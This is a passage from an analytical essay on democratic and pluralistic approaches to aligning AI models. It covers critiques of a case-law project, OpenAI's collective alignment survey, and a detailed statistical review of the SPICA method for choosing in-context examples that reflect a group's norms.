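Public control is also weak if the company can ignore the outcome. Moats and Ganguly cite Marci Harris, of the civic technology organization POPVOX, who argued that participation without binding results is only "market research". Members of several grant teams told them that OpenAI had not interfered with the work, but many had the impression that the company wasn't very interested in the results. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a public "AI Court" that would curate a repository of cases testing the meaning of an AI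 constitution. This would take the choice of cases away from researchers and companies, but people would then have to agree on who appoints the court.

### Caputo's assessment

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the project with constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on written principles. A model told to be fair has to rely on whatever "fair" meant in its training data. Like Chen and Zhang, Caputo thinks cases can make the meaning of such words more specific, which could make the model's behavior more predictable.

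Cases may also make agreement easier. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons. In the game company case, one rater might want the chatbot to mention children's privacy law because companies exploit children, and another might want it to because the owner could face a large fine.

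Caputo has two main objections. First, the experts decide which facts the model varies, so the public only judges differences the experts thought important. This narrows the range of views before the public has any say. Second, nobody can fully predict what a model will infer from the cases, because any two cases are alike in countless ways. If raters prefer specific answers for the game company, a model might infer that questions about data privacy deserve specific answers, or that businesses do. The two readings would lead to different answers for a teenager who asks about data privacy. More cases could show which reading is intended, but Caputo considers it impractical to cover nearly every possibility.

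Caputo suggests dropping the experts from this step. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would write cases that apply them, and people would judge the results. If people who had chosen different principles gave the same answer to a case, that answer would have broad support. Caputo also wants the public to debate which similarities between cases should count, much as Congress can pass a law to overturn a court's interpretation.

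This would give the public more control, but it could lose the experts' knowledge of which facts matter. Few people without legal training would think to ask about DACA status in a drunk-driving case. If the language model also left it out, nobody would judge a case in which it mattered. A compromise would be to let both experts and the public propose facts to vary. Caputo is sympathetic to the project and began working with the Washington team after writing the essay.

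### What OpenAI did next

In January 2024 OpenAI announced a new Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input on model behavior and to run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. In the talk that spring, Lee said the system was building on ideas from the grant program, including those Feng presented at the same event. Lee didn't specify which of Feng's ideas OpenAI was using.

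OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that also began with particular cases. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The differences were mostly in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

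OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec and adopted some of those changes after internal review. The judgments led to new written rules, whereas the Case Law project would have used the judgments themselves as precedents. OpenAI chose the prompts, made the final decisions, and did not ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. It acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

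OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec's role to that of a constitution and case law together. The Model Spec includes a few example prompts with good and bad answers, often close to the boundary of a rule. Like precedents, these examples show how a rule applies, but OpenAI approves the document through its own internal process. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 post names the Case Law project, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the project influenced them.

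The 2025 survey also focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI left their disagreements to future research, though it suggested that models might one day have several sets of defaults, each reflecting different values.

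## SPICA: choosing examples that reflect a group's norms

A developer can give a model different defaults for different groups without retraining it by changing the examples in its input. In *SPICA*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose those examples. The name stands for "Scenarios for Pluralistic In-Context Alignment", where "pluralistic" means that different groups may get different answers and "in-context alignment" means steering a model with such examples.

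*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) found that examples affected a model's behavior more than the system instructions or the formatting around them. Most systems choose examples by picking the stored prompts whose embeddings are closest to the user's prompt. But two groups that both want a chatbot to be helpful and safe may disagree about which matters more, so the closest example may illustrate something a group considers minor.

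Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks, "Should I believe in God?" One stored prompt is a request for the pros and cons of religion, and its preferred answer lists some of each. Another is a question about whether to lie to a friend to spare their feelings, and in its preferred answer the chatbot declines to make personal decisions. For a group that mainly wants chatbots to stay out of personal decisions, the prompt about lying is the better example, even though it isn't about religion.

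### The scenario bank

SPICA draws its examples from a bank of scenarios, each consisting of a prompt, several possible responses, and individuals' ratings of those responses. Chen and colleagues used five response strategies, adapted from the legal workshops: refusing, giving brief facts, giving detailed facts, setting out several perspectives, and giving an opinion. They had a model write answers for each strategy because its usual answers might all reflect one outlook, which would leave some groups with no answer they would rate highly.

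Having people rate several responses to the same prompt also makes a low rating easier to interpret. If someone gives a refusal 2 out of 5, their other ratings show whether they prefer a different response or consider the refusal the best of five bad ones.

The bank stores each person's ratings instead of a group average, so researchers can sort the same people into new groups without collecting the ratings again. They can also see whether an average of 3 comes from people who agree or from a mix of high and low ratings.

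### Scoring a scenario

A good example is one whose ratings match what the group would think of the same strategies on the new prompt. Let $r(y)$ be the group's rating of response strategy $y$ on the new prompt and $r'(y)$ its rating of that strategy on the stored one. The mismatch is:

$$L(r,r') = \sqrt{\sum_{y}\left(r(y)-r'(y)\right)^2}$$

Suppose a group would give refusing a new prompt a 2 and answering it a 5. A stored scenario where refusing got a 1 and answering got a 5 has a mismatch of 1, so it is a better guide than a scenario where both got a 3, which has a mismatch of about 2.24.

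When a user asks something new, nobody has rated the possible responses yet, so the program has to predict the mismatch. Besides similarity, it uses two scores that Chen and colleagues adapted from Jay Jackson's 1960 theory of social norms.

Stability measures how far a group's members agree. For a stored scenario $x'$, let $P$ be the people who rated it, $Y$ the responses, $r_p(x',y)$ person $p$'s rating of response $y$, and $\bar r(x',y)$ the group's average rating of that response. Stability is the negative of the variance between members, averaged over the responses:

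$$g_{\text{stability}}(x') = -\frac{1}{|Y||P|}\sum_{y \in Y}\sum_{p \in P}\left(r_p(x',y)-\bar r(x',y)\right)^2$$

Contrast measures how much each member cares which response the model gives. It is the variance of one person's ratings around that person's own average, $\bar r_p(x')$, averaged over the group:

$$g_{\text{contrast}}(x') = \frac{1}{|P||Y|}\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{y \in Y}\left(r_p(x',y)-\bar r_p(x')\right)^2$$

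In these three invented scenarios, three people each rate "refuse" and then "answer".

| Prompt | Ratings | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I register to vote?" | (1, 5), (1, 5), (1, 5) | 0 | 4 |
| "Write a limerick about Congress." | (3, 3), (3, 3), (3, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| "Is abortion wrong?" | (1, 5), (5, 1), (3, 3) | −2.67 | 2.67 |

Everyone wants the voting prompt answered and feels strongly about it. Nobody minds how the limerick prompt is handled. Two people have strong but opposite views on the abortion prompt. The limerick and abortion prompts have the same average ratings, 3 and 3, so they would be indistinguishable in a bank that stored only averages.

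The contrast formula above follows the paper's description rather than its printed equation. The equation subtracts the group's average for each response, as stability does, instead of each person's own average. Contrast would then always equal stability with the sign reversed (0 for the voting prompt), so it would add no information. This is probably a slip in the notation, because Chen and colleagues report separate weights for the two scores.

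A low contrast score is also ambiguous. A person who rates every response 3, which meant "undecided" on the scale, may not care what the chatbot does or may be unable to decide. Chen's earlier annotation tool asked for ranges partly to capture this kind of uncertainty, but SPICA used single ratings.

The program combines the two scores with $d(x,x')$, the similarity measure between the new prompt $x$ and the stored one:

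$$\bar d(x,x') = w_d\,d(x,x') + w_s\,g_{\text{stability}}(x') + w_c\,g_{\text{contrast}}(x') + c$$

A separate linear regression for each group finds the weights $w_d$, $w_s$ and $w_c$ and the constant $c$ that best predict the mismatch. The scenarios with the lowest predicted mismatch become the examples.

Only the similarity term depends on what the user asked, so a scenario with a favorable combination of stability and contrast ranks higher for every question, related or not. This may suit a group with general preferences, such as a dislike of refusals on any topic. Chen and colleagues suspect that the religious groups in their experiment had more such preferences. For the non-religious groups, the regression sometimes even favored less similar prompts.

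### Showing the examples to a model

For the voting question, the developer could show the model the text of the best-rated response, which explains how to register, or just an instruction that describes the strategy, such as giving detailed facts. The developer can also include the worst-rated response or instruction, labeled as inappropriate, which makes four possible designs.

Including the worst option could help because one good answer is consistent with several different preferences. Given only a detailed answer about voting, a model might infer that the group likes long answers. Adding a refusal marked as inappropriate gives it more reason to infer that the group objects to refusals.

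### The experiment

Chen and colleagues recruited 544 people in the United States and divided them into four groups by party (Democrat or Republican) and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. The prompts came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models. The researchers kept only conversations in which PRISM's participants had been guided to discuss values or controversial topics. They put 360 prompts in the scenario bank, used 150 to fit the weights and compare the four designs, and saved 75 for a final test. They tried the method with gpt-4o and with llama3-8b, a small open model.

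Each person rated responses to 15 prompts, so each combination of prompt and model had only two raters from each group. A scenario's stability therefore depended on whether two people happened to agree.

Retrieval by similarity alone gave an average mismatch of about 1.60 between a new prompt and the retrieved scenarios for both models. SPICA reduced it to 1.42 for gpt-4o and 1.44 for llama3-8b. With llama3-8b, nearly all the improvement was in the two religious groups.

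This is weak evidence because the researchers measured the mismatch on the same 150 prompts they had used to fit the weights. They also averaged it over every pairing of a stored scenario's rater with a new prompt's rater, which favors scenarios whose raters agree. Suppose both raters of a new prompt give a refusal 3. A stored scenario where both raters gave a refusal 3 has no mismatch, but one where they gave it 1 and 5 has a mismatch of 2 in every pairing, even though the average is the same. Choosing stable scenarios therefore tends to lower the measured mismatch even when the group's average view is no closer.

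Next, 240 people rated answers that the models wrote with each design. All four designs used SPICA's retrieval. The table shows the average difference in rating, on a five-point scale, from a control answer that the model wrote without examples.

| What the model saw | gpt-4o | llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Best instruction | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Best and worst instructions | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Best response | −0.04 | −0.06 |
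| Best and worst responses | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Showing gpt-4o the best and worst responses produced a statistically significant gain (p = 0.030). Chen and colleagues used this design and the best instruction in the final test.

For that test they recruited another 120 people. A third of them rated answers fitted to all four groups together, which left about 20 people in each group to rate answers fitted to their own. These are the results for gpt-4o, again compared with the control:

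| Group | Similarity alone | SPICA, best instruction | SPICA, best and worst responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| All four groups | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

No method was significantly better overall. Non-religious Republicans rated SPICA with best and worst responses 0.16 points higher than similarity alone (p = 0.044). Religious Republicans also rated it 0.16 points higher, but this narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The small model's best result was only 0.005 points above the control.

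Chen and colleagues cite David Rozado's finding that many language models favor liberal views. They conclude that SPICA mainly helps groups that models usually serve less well, and emphasize that all four groups preferred its answers to the control. But both Democratic groups rated SPICA slightly lower than similarity alone, so the results became more even partly because Democrats gained less.

The effects are also tiny. A gain of 0.16 is equivalent to about one rating in six rising by a single point. With four groups, two versions of SPICA and two models, there were 16 possible comparisons with similarity alone, so one result at p = 0.044 could easily be due to chance. A strict correction for the four groups alone would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and the result would no longer be significant.

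### Did better retrieval cause the gains?

The final test changed both how examples were retrieved and which responses the model saw. The method that used similarity alone showed the model only the best response, while the more successful version of SPICA also showed the worst one. The Republicans' gains could therefore have come from showing the worst responses rather than from better retrieval.

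The earlier comparison of designs makes this plausible. Retrieval stayed the same throughout, yet adding the worst response raised gpt-4o's ratings by 0.20 points among non-religious Republicans and 0.15 among religious Republicans, about as much as the total gain in the final test. Chen and colleagues did not test retrieval by similarity alone with both best and worst responses, which would have separated the two explanations.

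Lower mismatch did not reliably lead to better answers either. SPICA reduced the mismatch almost as much for llama3-8b as for gpt-4o, but people hardly noticed a difference in llama3-8b's answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model was worse at generalizing from examples. Much stronger models have since replaced both and might learn more from the same examples. But a commercial model's existing training and safeguards limit how much examples can change its answers, and newer models may have more of both.

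### Group values or common values

Some people rated answers fitted to all four groups together, which gives a rough check on whether fitting answers to each group separately helped. With gpt-4o, the best pooled method scored 0.11 points above the control, compared with 0.07 for the best group-specific method. With llama3-8b, the figures were 0.20 and 0.005. Different people rated the two kinds of answer and the samples were small, so this doesn't show that pooling is better. But it also doesn't support the main reason to use SPICA, the idea that people prefer answers fitted to their own group.

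SPICA's scores added little when the groups were pooled. Chen and colleagues expected this because such a mixed group is unlikely to share many norms. They expect the same for any group whose members have little in common. They suggest starting with a few groups that have strong norms, then combining these groups to represent people who belong to several.

It isn't clear that the four groups in the experiment had norms in the usual sense. A Reddit community has members who talk to each other and moderators who make decisions on its behalf. The religious Democrats in this study were strangers who filled in a survey separately and whom the researchers grouped together. Two of them agreeing about a refusal is a much weaker basis for a rule than a decision by moderators. Chen and colleagues chose party and religion partly because they could recruit people that way. They say that they don't endorse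 dividing people like this, and that culture or community might work better.

They also warn that groups with their own AI tools could end up in echo chambers. An earlier version of the paper, *SPICA* (2024), discusses this at more length. It argues that fitting models to demographic and ideological groups might make each group happier but fragment society further, whereas seeking consensus can help people find common values or build new ones. Chen and colleagues therefore want to balance the two approaches, but they don't say which questions should get a common answer.

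One possible line is between preferences and facts. A religious group might reasonably want a chatbot to discuss prayer differently with its members than with other users, but the safety of a vaccine doesn't depend on who is asking. SPICA can't draw this line itself, and it could select a false answer as an example to follow if a group's members rated it highly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that factual accuracy needs separate work.

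### Later methods

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) matches responses to an explicit profile of values instead of a group's ratings. A language model scores each candidate response from 0 to 1 on attributes such as care and authority, using five similar examples that people have already scored. A program then picks the response closest to the profile.

Suppose a user wants a score of 1 for care and 0 for authority. A response that scores 0.9 and 0.6 is 0.61 away from this profile, and one that scores 0.6 and 0.1 is 0.41 away, so the program picks the second. Once the model has scored the responses, the program can match them to any other profile without new ratings. But someone has to name the attributes and set the profile, and people may find it easier to say which answer they like than how much authority they want in it. Adams and colleagues report that their method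 beat two other steerable methods, but they did not test it against SPICA.

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PICACO*, try to make a single answer respect several values at once. A model asked for advice that both respects tradition and offers some excitement may neglect one of the two. Their program samples answers under the current instruction and keeps those that best express all the values without copying irrelevant details from the example texts. It then looks for a new instruction that makes such answers more likely, and repeats this for up to ten rounds.

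This method is closer to a search for common ground than to SPICA's separate answers, and it needs much less human labor because a language model scores how well each answer expresses the values. Jiang and colleagues report that it balanced up to eight values better than several other methods did. But language models also judged the final answers, so we can't tell from this result whether people who hold those values would be satisfied with them.
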